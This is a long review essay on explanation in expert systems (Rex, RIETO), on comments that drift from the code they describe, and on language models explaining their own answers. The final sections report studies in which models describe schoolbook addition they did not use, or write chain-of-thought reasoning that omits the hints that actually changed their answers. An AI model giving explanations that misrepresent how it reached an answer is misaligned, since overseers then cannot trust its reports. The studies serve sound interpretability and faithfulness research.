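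The old Digitalis Advisor's cluttered account of myxedema shows what they had in mind, but XPLAIN's improvements didn't satisfy them either. In *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving*, Wick (1994) called XPLAIN's explanations excellent but thought their information best suited to knowledge engineers. That seems harsh, since a medical student could follow XPLAIN's four sentences about potassium.

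Wick and Thompson's alternative was reconstructive explanation, in which a separate process builds an explanation after the expert system has reached a conclusion. The explanation need not follow the system's own steps. They built a prototype called Rex and argued for the approach again in a longer paper, *Reconstructive expert system explanation* (Wick and Thompson, 1992).

### How Rex builds an explanation

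Lacave and Díez (2004), in *A review of explanation methods for heuristic expert systems*, describe the process:

1. The expert system solves the problem and produces a set of clues about its reasoning.
2. A filter decides which clues to pass on.
3. An explanation module searches its own knowledge of the subject for concepts that justify those clues.
4. Another module turns the result into English.

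Rex departs from MYCIN and XPLAIN in the third step. According to Barzilay and colleagues, the knowledge Rex uses in this step is mainly about cause and effect and is completely separate from the expert system's. Rex uses it to build a causal chain from the input data to the conclusion that the expert system has already reached.

Rex can vary how closely its explanation follows the trace. Kühn and Birk (1993), in *Reconstructive Integrated Explanation of Lathe Production Plans*, note that this lets it serve different audiences, so an engineer could ask for an explanation close to the trace.

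In an invented example of loose coupling, a program that inspects dams has a rule that if more water is seeping under a dam than before and the dam is over 50 years old, the water is eroding the soil underneath. The separate explanation knowledge contains three causal links: erosion puts soil into the drainage water, erosion leaves gaps under the dam, and gaps let more water through. The dam being inspected is 62 years old, its seepage has increased, and its drainage water is muddy.

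| Item | In the program's reasoning | In the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Increased seepage | a condition of the rule | an effect of the gaps |
| Age of 62 years | a condition of the rule | absent |
| Muddy water | absent | soil that the erosion has carried away |
| Erosion | the conclusion | the cause of the seepage and the mud |

The engineer responsible for the dam would probably prefer the explanation to a printout of the rule, and would learn more about dams from it.

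Barzilay and colleagues objected that finding causal chains is very similar to the reasoning the expert system has already done, so Rex repeats much of that work. Finding a path to a known conclusion is easier than choosing the right conclusion from several, which partly answers the objection but also makes it easy to find a path to a wrong conclusion. If heavy rain had caused both the seepage and the mud, erosion would be the wrong conclusion, but the same three links would still lead to it and the explanation would read just as well.

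### Why the feed is 0.45

Kühn and Birk, at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, applied the reconstructive approach to lathes, machines that rotate a piece of metal against a cutting tool. An expert system planned the sequence of cuts, and a tool called RIETO explained the plan. Unlike Rex, RIETO always ignored the trace and shared a knowledge base with the planning program.

The planner worked from the general to the specific. It described the workpiece in abstract terms, found an outline plan that suited such workpieces, and filled in the details. RIETO retraced none of this. When a user asked why part of the plan had a certain value, it looked for a rule that passed four tests:

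1. The rule's conclusion is about the attribute in question.
2. The rule's conditions hold for this workpiece.
3. The rule's conclusion agrees with the plan.
4. The rule is the most specific of those left.

In the published session, the user asks why the insert, the cutting part of the tool, has size 15. RIETO replies that "a square insert of size 15 should be used" for cuts with a medium chip section. When the user asks for the source of this rule, RIETO gives the title of a textbook. The planner may have used the same rule, but RIETO didn't check. It would have given the same answer about a plan a person had drawn up. For this reason it had no equivalent of MYCIN's HOW command.

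The third test, as Kühn and Birk acknowledge, introduces a bias in favor of the plan. Two of the rules they quote show what this bias can hide. Both concern the feed, which is how far the tool advances with each rotation. One rule gives the typical feed for a rough cut as more than 0.3 mm, and the other recommends 0.8 mm for a rough cut in cast iron. Suppose the plan specifies 0.45 mm for such a cut. (One of the cuts in their sample plan has this feed, but they don't work through this case.)

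If the user asks why, RIETO would print the general rule. Both rules pass the first two tests, but the cast-iron rule fails the third because it conflicts with the plan. A feed of 0.45 satisfies the general rule, but so would 0.4 or 1.0, and the user would not learn that the more specific cast-iron rule recommends almost twice as much.

The user could also ask "Why not 0.8?" RIETO would then sort the relevant rules into three groups:

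| Group | Rules in it |
|---|---|
| Supports 0.45 and not 0.8 | none |
| Supports 0.8 and not 0.45 | the cast-iron rule |
| Supports both | the general rule |

This answer is better than anything in a typical trace because it shows that the knowledge base contains a reason to prefer 0.8 and none to prefer 0.45. An explainer that doesn't depend on the planner's reasoning can reveal flaws in the plan, which is a serious argument for the approach. But the user has to either suspect a problem and propose the right alternative or click the "Info?" button, which lists every applicable rule, whether or not it supports the plan.

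### Reconstruction by human experts

Wick supported reconstruction by comparing it with how people explain their own reasoning. Citing Ericsson and Simon (1984), he wrote that experts cannot recall many details of how they solved a problem. When asked to explain their solution, they combine a partial memory with other knowledge, such as what the textbooks say. He suggested that this freedom might be part of why human explanations are so good.

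The comparison with human experts shows that people can understand and use explanations of this kind, but it is a weaker reason for programs to produce them. Experts reconstruct their reasoning partly because they have forgotten it, whereas a program can store every step. In *Explanation and the Theory of Expert Problem Solving*, Chandrasekaran (1990) writes that a program would have to "concoct" a justification when it has no access to records of its problem solving, or when those records are unnecessary or incomprehensible to the user. Human forgetfulness is an example of the first circumstance, but the argument for Rex depends on the second.

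An explanation that differs from an expert's actual reasoning can mislead. Suppose a doctor suspects pneumonia as soon as a patient walks in, and later tells a colleague that the diagnosis was based on the chest X-ray. The colleague will assume, perhaps wrongly, that a clear X-ray would have changed the doctor's mind, but will still have learned a good reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia. Wick's claim was about how good such explanations are, and an explanation can give very good reasons for a conclusion while misdescribing how the expert reached it.

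Wick observed that people sometimes notice something they had missed when they explain a problem to somebody else. A trace can't easily reproduce this experience. He proposed that an expert system could likewise change its reasoning in response to its own reconstructed explanations. For example, it could raise its confidence in a hypothesis that several methods of reasoning supported. This would partly answer the fidelity argument, because the explanation would then have influenced the decision.

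Combining the certainties of two lines of reasoning would also be easy to get wrong. HUMBLE's formula combines two certainties of 0.6 into 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.84. That increase is reasonable if the two lines of reasoning rely on different evidence, but if both rely on the same measurement of seepage under a dam, the program has counted that measurement twice. Wick presented the idea as a possibility and did not describe a system that used it.

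### True of the dam, false of the program

Wick distinguished world explanations from decision explanations. A world explanation describes something outside the program, such as how the heart works, while a decision explanation describes the steps taken to solve a problem. Southwick (1991), in *Explaining reasoning*, made a similar distinction. If a dog comes in soaking wet, rain explains why it is wet, but not how somebody came to think it was raining.

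The account of the eroding dam is a good world explanation, but it is false as a decision explanation because the program relied on the dam's age and ignored the mud. The difference matters at the next dam, which is 60 years old and has increased seepage but clear drainage water. An engineer who took the explanation as an account of the program's reasoning would not expect the program to diagnose erosion again, but it will. The explanation also omits the program's crude 50-year cut-off, which is the part of its reasoning that most needs checking.

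The fidelity requirement of Moore and Paris rules out such an explanation. They disagreed with Wick and Thompson over whether an explanation could include reasons that had played no part in the decision, but neither side wanted a literal trace. Paris had written a workshop paper with Wick and Thompson in 1988 on how the line of explanation differs from the line of reasoning, and the planner in the Explainable Expert Systems project also selected and reorganized what it presented to the user.

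Chandrasekaran compared such an explanation to a mathematical proof, which can persuade readers without showing how the mathematician discovered the theorem. But a valid proof guarantees that the theorem follows from its assumptions, however it was discovered, and most explanations provide no such guarantee. All three causal links in the dam explanation can be true while the conclusion is false, because rain would account for the same observations. When an explanation leaves its conclusion uncertain, it helps to know how the program chose that conclusion. Chandrasekaran's own group concentrated on the other method, which he called "introspecting", in which a program examines its own knowledge and the record of what it did.

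Kühn and Birk asked whether a reconstructed explanation deceives the user. They conceded the point for developers, who need a trace to check that the program applies its knowledge correctly. For end users, they argued, how closely the explanation matches the planner's reasoning matters less than how close the plan it supports is to the best possible one. An explanation misleads users if its arguments favor a plan far from the best one, and the planner misleads them if it produces such a plan.

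They also thought it reasonable to assume that the explanation would usually be closer to the best plan than the planner's own plan was. RIETO could consider everything relevant to one attribute, whereas the planner probably had to ignore some knowledge to find a plan. They didn't test this assumption, and it could fail. With invented numbers, if the best feed were 0.55 mm, the planner's 0.45 would be closer to it than the 0.8 that the rules favored. A planner might also choose a lower feed than usual to suit another part of the plan, and a tool that looks at one attribute at a time could easily miss the reason.

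Whether a reconstructed explanation deceives users depends largely on its wording. A program that reached its conclusion another way can truthfully say "Muddy water is a sign of erosion", but not "I concluded that there was erosion because the water was muddy". Like Swartout's white lies, a reconstructed explanation does less harm if users know what it is. The explainer could tell them that it is giving reasons to accept the conclusion and that the program may have reached it differently. Users who wanted the program's own reasons would then know to ask for the trace.

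### When only one knowledge base changes

With two knowledge bases, maintainers can update one and forget the other. Suppose they replace the dam program's age condition with a test for sinkholes near the dam but leave the explanation knowledge unchanged. The explanation of the 62-year-old dam still refers to mud and gaps, and it is as true of the dam as before. Unlike canned text, it never described the program's rule, so changing the rule doesn't make it less accurate. But users get no sign that the program now works differently.

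Adding a conclusion to the program has a more obvious effect. If the program begins to diagnose earthquake damage but the explanation knowledge doesn't cover earthquakes, the explainer will find no path from the data to the conclusion. This is inconvenient, but it misleads nobody as long as the program reports that it has no explanation.

Updating only the explanation knowledge is more dangerous, because the explanation can then be correct where the program's reasoning is wrong. The old Digitalis Advisor, for example, had a mistaken thyroid rule. If someone had attached a reconstructive explainer with the correct pharmacology, physicians would have read that myxedema slows the removal of the drug. That explanation is true and supports the program's decision to lower the dose, but it would have hidden the mistake that Swartout later found.

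Separate knowledge can also expose mistakes, if the explainer reports its failures. When RIETO found relevant rules but none that agreed with the plan, it reported that it could not justify the value and listed the rules that suggested a different one. If only one of the two knowledge sources had been updated, this message would show that they disagreed, but not which was out of date.

RIETO's shared knowledge base removed much of the risk of one-sided updates, but some canned text remained. RIETO selected rules by their formal versions, then printed the English version the developers had stored with each rule. One formal rule in the paper requires a feed below 0.8 mm for rough cuts in cast iron, to prevent tool wear. If an engineer lowered the limit to 0.6 mm in the formal rule but didn't update the English, RIETO would use the new limit to choose an explanation but could print the old one.

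### The dispute at the workshops

Researchers argued for several years about whether explanation is a primary task for an expert system, on the same level as solving the problem, or an addition that communicates the result. Wick recalled "heated discussion" at workshops on explanation during the US national AI conferences of 1988 and 1990. He wrote that by 1993, most participants at a workshop at an international AI conference saw explanation as a primary task. He considered this a significant change in mind-set and also reported growing acceptance of reconstructive techniques.

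Wick was a leading advocate of these techniques, and he gave no count of votes or participants. People who attend a workshop on explanation are also more likely than most to think explanation is important. And one can agree that explanation is a problem in its own right without accepting that it may depart from the program's reasoning. Explainable Expert Systems, for example, treated explanation as a planning problem but still required explanations to be faithful to that reasoning.

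The workshop's conclusions were more cautious than the talk of a new mind-set. Participants thought that knowing a system's actual method was mainly useful for answering comparative questions, such as "what if?" and "why not?" Reconstruction could make that knowledge unnecessary for "some classes of user", but it raised difficult issues of its own.

Wick expected many results over the next few years. But when Lacave and Díez surveyed the field in 2004, they found isolated pieces of work that developers seldom used in real applications. They judged that most expert systems of the time gave even worse explanations than MYCIN had.

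Rex appealed to developers partly because it promised to let them choose a method of reasoning without worrying about whether users could understand it. Wick suggested that if the method was too complicated, the explainer could substitute a simpler one when presenting the solution. This could save a lot of work, but it also removes a reason to keep the method simple enough for a physician or an engineer to check.

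### Which explanations persuade people

Advocates of expert systems had long assumed, with little evidence, that explanations would make users accept advice. *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice* (Ye and Johnson, 1995) tested this by having twenty practicing auditors evaluate an expert system's output in a laboratory. Ye and Johnson compared three types of explanation, based on a theoretical model of argument, and examined how each changed the auditors' beliefs about the system's conclusions. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed attitudes toward the system the most.

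This result supports Wick and Thompson's claim that users want more than a trace. The sample was small and drawn from one profession, but the participants were practicing professionals judging the kind of work they knew. The result doesn't favor Rex over XPLAIN, because both can supply justifications, and a reader may be unable to tell whether the knowledge in them played any part in the program.

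Ye and Johnson studied belief rather than accuracy. An explanation that makes people believe a conclusion helps them if the conclusion is right but harms them if it is wrong. Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in other fields that, like auditing, involve important judgments that are hard to verify. In those fields, a user who accepts bad advice because of a convincing explanation may not discover the mistake for a long time.

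Southwick had warned of this danger four years earlier. He wrote that some explanations make users feel happy with a conclusion without giving them the information they need to refute it. He proposed judging explanations by whether they let users act on a conclusion or reject it.

Some invented figures show how far the two standards can diverge. Suppose a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right:

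| Explanation | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Total accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48 | 12 | 60 |
| Persuasive | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Helps users spot errors | 72 | 6 | 78 |

Researchers who measured only acceptance would rank the persuasive explanation first. That explanation raises acceptance by half, but users are no better at telling good advice from bad, and 20% of what they accept is still wrong. With the other explanation, they accept just as much of the right advice, and the share that is wrong falls to about 8%. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to include some recommendations they knew to be wrong and count how often users rejected them.

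## Comments in source code, where drift has been measured

Published rule listings such as HUMBLE's are too few to show how often prewritten explanations drift from the programs they describe, but comments in ordinary source code provide much more evidence. A comment is a programmer's note beside the code, usually explaining what it does or how to use it. The computer skips comments when it runs the program, so they can be wrong without affecting how it runs. Most projects keep a version history, which stores each set of changes (a commit) with its date and author. Researchers can check millions of commits to see whether the people who changed the code also changed the comment.

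Comments resemble the text that authors attached to rules in expert system shells, because a person writes both the formal part and the English. If programmers forget to update a comment that is on the same screen as the code, people who maintained expert systems probably forgot to update their explanation texts too. The comparison is much weaker for harm, because comments address programmers, who can read the code themselves, and no patient's dose depends directly on them. A false comment does damage only if a programmer believes it and then writes faulty code. Many comments also give instructions to other programmers, and if the code breaks a sensible instruction, the error is in the code.

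### How often comments change with the code

In *Do code and comments co-evolve?* (2007), Fluri and colleagues followed three open-source programs, ArgoUML, Azureus and JDT Core, through successive versions. They found that 97% of comment changes happened in the same revision as the related code change, and that programmers barely commented new code.

The 97% is a share of the comment changes that programmers made, so it leaves out the ones they should have made but didn't. Suppose that 1,000 edits to a program make 300 comments false, and programmers correct 100 of them, 97 right away and 3 later. The figure would be 97%, although 200 comments are still false. The 97% does suggest that programmers who don't fix a comment along with the code seldom come back to it.

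Wen, Nagy and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Code-Comment Inconsistencies*, started from the code changes instead. They used a program to sort the changes in 3.3 million commits from 1,500 popular Java projects into 18 kinds, such as changes to a condition or to a fixed value. Then they checked whether a comment on the same method (a named piece of code that does one job) or on the surrounding class had changed too. Method comments changed in 7% of cases and class comments in 13%, so between 13% and 20% of code changes came with a comment change, depending on how much the two groups overlap.

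The other 80% or more of code changes did not necessarily make comments false. If a programmer makes a sorting routine faster, "sorts the list by date" is still true. Wen and colleagues make this point themselves, and nobody has counted how many of those comments needed a change. They also present their result as confirming the earlier study, which found that code changes had prompted between 23% and 52% of comment changes. Neither result can confirm the other, because the earlier one is a share of comment changes and theirs is a share of code changes.

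Changes to fixed values were among the kinds of code change least likely to come with a comment change. The calcium threshold in the Digitalis Advisor, which went from 10 to 11, was such a value. In one of the projects, bitcoinj, a programmer corrected the name of a setting from `connectionTimeoutMillis` to `connectTimeoutMillis` because the wrong name had kept the program from setting its timeouts properly. A usage example in a comment kept the wrong name until a later commit.

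### What programmers fix

Wen and colleagues also read 500 commits whose messages suggested that somebody had updated an outdated comment. Of these, 362 concerned comments. The largest group, 136 commits, changed descriptions of what the code does: 53 added detail, 35 corrected a wrong description, and 25 updated the comment to match new behavior. Another 54 commits dealt with notes about known problems or unfinished work, which programmers sometimes left in place after finishing the work.

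Some of the wrong comments had never been true. In a program for generating QR codes, somebody had copied a comment from another line that did a similar calculation in a different way. Other comments became wrong when the code changed. A programmer on the alluxio project renamed a variable but forgot to update the one comment that mentioned it, and the comment was fixed 20 days later. In Apache Cordova, a comment describing the old design of a class remained for about a year.

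This sample can't show how common false comments are, since it contains only those that somebody noticed, fixed and mentioned in a commit message. The categories are also rough. Two people classified each commit, and a third had to settle the 51% on which they disagreed.

One finding applies to explanations more generally. Some comments gave the reason for a design choice, and when the code changed and the reason no longer applied, programmers deleted the comment without replacing it. This made the comments consistent with the code again but left the next reader with no reason for the design.

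### Checking a comment against the code

Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2007) describe their tool, *iComment*, as the first to compare comments with code automatically. It handled only two topics, one of which was locks. A lock keeps two parts of a program from changing the same data at once. Each part acquires the lock before it uses the data and releases it afterwards.

In the Mozilla browser's code, a function called `ConvertToSID` came with this comment:

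```
/* Caller must hold cache lock when calling this. */
```

iComment found the comment to be wrong in roughly these steps:

1. It collected comments that contained the word "lock" together with a related word such as "hold".
2. A classifier, which the researchers had trained on a small sample they labeled by hand, matched the comment to a rule template: a certain lock must be claimed before entering a certain function.
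3. iComment filled the blanks. It took the lock from the object of the verb "hold" and the function from the code just below the comment.
4. It followed the possible paths through the program and counted the places that obeyed the rule and the places that broke it. In one place, the program released the cache lock and then called `ConvertToSID`.
5. It guessed which side was at fault. If more than about 80% of the places obeyed a rule, it treated the exceptions as bugs in the code. If more than about 75% broke it, it reported a bad comment.

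A Mozilla developer replied, "I should have removed that comment about needing to hold the lock."

The last step is a kind of majority vote. If nine out of ten callers acquire the lock, the tenth probably omits it by mistake. If only one does, the comment is probably out of date. If six do, iComment reports nothing by default. In doubtful cases, Tan and colleagues leaned towards treating the comment as wrong, because programmers test code before releasing it but cannot test comments.

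They ran the tool on Linux, Mozilla, Wine and Apache. It extracted 1,832 rules and reported 98 mismatches, of which 60 were real. The researchers judged 33 of the 60 to be bugs in the code and 27 to be bad comments. Developers had confirmed 12 of the bugs and 7 of the bad comments by publication.

In more than half of the 60 mismatches, the comment was probably right. This complicates applying the fidelity argument to comments. Text generated from the code would have matched the buggy code in all 33 cases, so nobody could have used it to find the bugs. Tan and colleagues thought that at least 37 of the mismatches would have been very hard to detect from the code alone, because different parts of the code agreed with each other. Comments are useful as a check because people write them separately from the code, which is also why they can drift.

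### Whether false comments lead to bugs

Tan and colleagues found two cases in Mozilla's bug reports where comments had clearly misled programmers. One comment gave the wrong command for freeing a piece of memory, and a programmer used it. In the other case, according to comments on two networking functions, the program would wait until an operation had finished, but whether it waited depended on a setting. According to the bug report, many developers had believed the comments and had written "some very wrong code." This is better evidence of harm than any of the expert system manuals provide, though two cases don't show how often it happens.

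Radmanesh, Imani and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Code Comment Inconsistency on Bug Introducing*, looked for a statistical link between inconsistent comments and the introduction of bugs in eight Apache projects. They used an algorithm to trace bug fixes back to the commits that had introduced the bugs, and sampled an equal number of other commits for comparison. For each commit, they had the language model GPT-3.5 judge whether comments still matched the code in methods changed during the previous seven days.

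| Comment | Records from commits that introduced a bug | Records from other commits | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did not match the code | 5,067 | 3,313 | 1.53 |
| Matched the code | 34,183 | 33,962 | 1.01 |

Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 1.52, so mismatched comments were associated with bugs. (A summary table in the same paper has different counts, which would give about 1.42.) In individual projects the ratio ranged from 0.72 to 2.68. Over fourteen days it was only 1.14, and for mismatches from the earlier of the two weeks it was 0.95, which indicates no link. Radmanesh and colleagues concluded that a mismatch is most harmful soon after it arises.

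The same commit could also have produced both the mismatch and the bug, because the researchers judged each comment against the code as it stood in the commit under study. The bug can even be the mismatch itself. If a comment correctly says that a method returns an empty list when a file is missing, and a faulty edit makes the method crash instead, the comment no longer matches the code but hasn't misled anyone. This would also explain why the link disappears after a week, even though a false comment should be about as misleading in its second week as in its first. The study supports treating a fresh mismatch as a warning sign, but it is weak evidence that stale comments cause bugs.

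### Language models as checkers

iComment needed a template for every kind of rule, while a language model can read any comment. The obvious approach is to show a model the code and the documentation and ask whether they agree, but this works badly without further help. Xu, Wahab and colleagues (2025), in *DocPrism*, found that it flagged over 90% of functions, largely because models treated the normal brevity of a description as an inconsistency. Their own method cut the share of flagged functions from 98% to 14%. It raised the F1 score, which combines how many alarms are real with how many errors the tool finds, from 0.22 to 0.77. They also estimated that at least 11% of the pairs of code and documentation they examined, across four programming languages, contained an actual error.

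*CASCADE* (Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an inconsistency that a model can miss. The widely used Java method `startsWithAny` checks whether a text begins with any of several strings. Its documentation called the check case-insensitive, so "HELLO World!" should have counted as beginning with "hell". The code is case-sensitive, and the developers later corrected the documentation. The error was probably another copying mistake, which would mean the comment had never been true. The comparison of letters happens in a different function several calls away. When the researchers asked gpt-4.1-mini whether there was an inconsistency, it usually answered no.

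The CASCADE tool has a model write tests from the documentation and runs them on the code. In one example, a test that expects "HELLO World!" to match "hell" fails. The model may have misunderstood the documentation, so CASCADE also has it write a new version of the method from the documentation and runs the same tests on that. It reports a problem only if the new version passes at least one test that the original failed and every test that the original passed.

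Kiecker and colleagues tried this on 71 Java methods whose developers had admitted and fixed an error in the documentation, mixed with methods whose documentation was correct:

| Method of checking | Errors found | Alarms that were real, if half the methods had errors | Alarms that were real, if a tenth did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking a model "Is there an inconsistency?" | 54% | 56% | 10% |
| DocChecker, an earlier trained detector | 96% | 49% | 10% |
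| CASCADE | 21% | 88% | 39% |

Flagging methods at random would give 50% and 10% in the last two columns, so the first two approaches were close to guessing, though the best of four ways of asking the question reached 20% in the last column. CASCADE's alarms are worth reading, but it misses four out of five errors. On real projects, with an older model, it produced 30 confirmed findings and 44 false alarms. The researchers reported 13 of the findings, and maintainers have since fixed 10. In at least one case the documentation was right and the code crashed. These results all come from small models from 2024 and 2025, and the best current models would probably do considerably better.

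Sun, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *We Must Have Missed This Comment*, asked the narrower question of whether functions mentioned in Linux kernel comments still exist. Their tool, ReCite, found 869 references to functions that had since disappeared, around 1% of the roughly 83,000 function mentions in comments. In 60.5% of their cases, the comment and the function were in different files. As with the children's dosing table, a reviewer who compares each comment only with the code beside it will miss the problem.

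In one case, a comment written in January 2010 referred to a function that was removed that April. The comment was still there more than fifteen years later, next to a line of code that could no longer run. To suggest a repair, ReCite traces the function through renamings and removals and gives this history to a language model. The researchers rated 200 suggestions and found that 42.5% could be applied directly, 46.5% needed some editing, and 11% were no use. Kernel maintainers accepted 50 of the 75 patches the researchers submitted.

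### When a program acts on the text

Some descriptions of code now directly affect the behavior of coding agents, which are language models that edit a project largely on their own. Agents such as Claude Code read an instruction file at the start of each session. As with comments, people write this file once and seldom revisit it, though they keep changing the code.

*Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of a team that switches to a new way of recording progress messages but leaves the old one in its instruction file. Claude Code typically pointed out in its reply that the file and the existing code disagreed, but followed the file anyway. In tests on 40 projects with two agents, the researchers then added a sentence to the user's own instructions giving existing code precedence over documentation. The agents mostly obeyed the outdated file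 without this sentence, but matched the existing code about 90% of the time with it. The sentence would presumably backfire for a team that had updated the file but not yet the code.

The effect depends on the task. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (2026) tested agents on 22 maintenance tasks with each instruction left stale, corrected or removed. In 732 runs, agents followed stale instructions when these were relevant to the task, sometimes even though the right information was available elsewhere. *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation* (2026) reports that agents edited documentation at a rate of 41.5%, which the researchers call high compared with human upkeep of comments. But they never observed an agent checking documentation against the code.

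### What the remedies check

A small invented example helps to compare the remedies. A company charges a fee for late payment:

```
# No fee for the first 14 days: bank transfers can take 10.
if days_late <= 14:
    fee = 0
```

A maintainer changes the 14 in the code to 7 and leaves the comment alone.

Tools for Python and Rust can run the examples in documentation as tests. An example showing that a payment 10 days late costs nothing would now fail, and the maintainer would find out within minutes. An example for day 3 would still pass. The tool compares only the example's result with the code's, so no test would fail even if the sentence about bank transfers had been false from the start. In bitcoinj, the program kept running with the wrong setting name, so an example that merely used the setting would probably have passed too.

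In literate programming, which Donald Knuth introduced in the 1980s, the programmer writes an essay for human readers with the code embedded in it, and a tool extracts the code for the computer. A maintainer who changes the 14 has to edit it in the middle of a paragraph about the grace period, which makes the paragraph harder to overlook. But no tool compares the essay with the code, so the essay can go out of date like any comment.

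A more modest fix is to take the fact out of the comment. Developers of Apache Groovy replaced a comment's list of supported Java versions with a link to the code that defines it. The late-fee comment could likewise refer to a named value, `GRACE_DAYS`. The comment would then point to the right number after any edit, though the reason it gives might be wrong.

Regenerating the comment from the code does the most to keep the two consistent. After the edit, a language model might write "No fee for the first 7 days", which is true. It could get a harder case wrong, since the code of `startsWithAny` alone doesn't show how the other function compares letters. But even a perfect model would lose the remark about bank transfers, because the code doesn't contain it, just as the old Digitalis Advisor's translated code could not explain what calcium had to do with the drug. That remark was also the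 only sign that the edit was a mistake. Customers whose bank takes ten days will now pay a fee although they sent the money on time, and a maintainer who reads the new comment will have no reason to suspect it.

Real comments contain such knowledge. One in Linux is a warning not to call a certain function while the system is handling an interrupt. Tan and colleagues considered that rule hard to infer from the code, even with advanced techniques. A model that also reads the version history, as ReCite's does, could recover some reasons if somebody recorded them there.

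Catala is a programming language for turning statutes into programs that calculate things like taxes or benefits. A Catala program places the text of the law beside the code that implements it, and *Catala* (2021) describes the language as a shared medium for lawyers and programmers. If the 14 days came from a statute, a lawyer reviewing the program would see the statute's 14 next to the code's 7. A person still has to make that comparison, but if the two disagree, the code is wrong because the statute has legal authority. iComment had to guess which side was wrong by counting. The statute also differs from the labels that authors attach to logic rules, which have no authority of their own. When a legislature amends the law, somebody has to replace the old text and revise the code. If nobody does either, the text and code will still agree, but both will be out of date.

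## Language models asked to explain their own answers

A language model is a large network of simple calculations that takes in a text and predicts the next word or part of a word. It builds an answer one piece at a time, and if the user then asks how it reached that answer, the same network writes the explanation in the same way. Both texts come from the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training has adjusted to improve its predictions.

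A language model asked to explain its answer may not use the knowledge that produced the answer. For example, its weights contain both a way of adding numbers and a great deal about how people describe adding numbers, and it can use the first for the answer and the second for the explanation. It may therefore fail to meet Moore and Paris's requirement that a program produce its explanations from the knowledge it uses to solve problems, even though nobody wrote the sentences in advance and there is no second knowledge base to update. RIETO, the tool that explained lathe plans, had a milder form of this problem because it never checked which rules the planner had used.

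The explanation must therefore depend on how the network produced this particular answer, as well as coming from the same network. If the network had reached the answer in another way, the explanation would have been different.

### How a model added 36 and 59

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model made by their employer, Anthropic. They found that the model added 36 and 59 using two parallel calculations. One estimated the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". The other worked out only the last digit, using what amounts to a memorized table in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

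The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method schools teach, but the researchers had found no sign that the model used it. They also traced how the model got 95 in this second conversation, in case it had worked differently there, and found the same two calculations.

The tracing took several steps, which a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out in full:

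1. The researchers trained a replacement model to imitate the original. It consists of 30 million features, units that often respond to something a person can recognize, such as a number ending in 6.
2. For each prompt, they added corrections for whatever the imitation got wrong. They copied the original's attention patterns, which control how information moves between words, without trying to explain them.
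3. They calculated how strongly each feature affected the others and the output, then removed the weak connections. The result is an attribution graph.
4. They labeled the features. For addition, they ran all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted which ones activated each feature.
5. They went back to the original model, suppressed or replaced some features, and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

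The last step matters most because a graph of an imitation is only a hypothesis about the original. The researchers found that the feature for "6 plus 9" was also active when the model filled in the year of an article in volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model predicted 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When they replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the prediction changed to 1998.

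This is good evidence that the feature does what its label says, but the whole account is still a simplification. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are successes. A carrying step could in principle be hidden in the part of the computation that the replacement model failed to capture. But other models also add in unfamiliar ways. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of helix, and proposed that the models add by manipulating it.

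The schoolbook explanation is partly right about the model, since 6 and 9 do determine the last digit. It is also a good reason to believe that the sum is 95, and in this respect it resembles Rex's reconstructive explanations. But the model would presumably have written the same thing whichever method it had used, so the user learns nothing about the method.

That could matter to someone trying to predict where the model will make mistakes. People who add by carrying often make mistakes by forgetting the carry, so 36 + 52 looks safe because it has no carry. In the simplified picture of the two calculations, an estimate of 82 for that sum would cause an error, because the nearest number ending in 8 is 78 and the right answer is 88.

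According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arises because the model learns the two skills differently. It learns to explain by imitating the explanations in its training text, and it learns to add because training strengthens whatever internal calculations lead to correct predictions. On this account, neither process would make the explanation match the calculation.

### Planting the cause of an answer

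The explanation of 36 + 59 came after the answer, so it could not have affected the answer. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Each new word depends on the words before it, so this reasoning can help to produce the answer, and many people treat it as an explanation. *Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) looked at 1,000 recent research papers that used chain of thought and estimated that 244 of them treated it as a way to make a model interpretable. Among papers on medical AI, the figure was 16 out of 42.

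Whether written reasoning names the real cause of an answer is hard to check when nobody knows the cause. Researchers get around this by planting one:

1. They ask a multiple-choice question and record the model's answer, say C.
2. They ask again with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A.
3. If the answer changes to A, the hint probably caused the change, since the rest of the prompt is the same.
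4. They check whether the reasoning mentions the hint.

A model that fails this test might write a page of chemistry in favor of A without mentioning the professor.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, credits the method to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, for example by attributing an answer to an authority or by arranging the answers to the sample questions in a pattern. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning never mentioned why. The essay *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* explains the logic, though it is skeptical of the broader conclusions people draw from this work. The simplest theory is that the question leads to the reasoning, which leads to the answer. If a biasing feature changes the answer but appears nowhere in the reasoning, it must have influenced the answer in some other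 way.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought. They added six kinds of hint to questions from MMLU, which covers academic subjects, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the amount of detail in an explanation is not evidence that it is complete.

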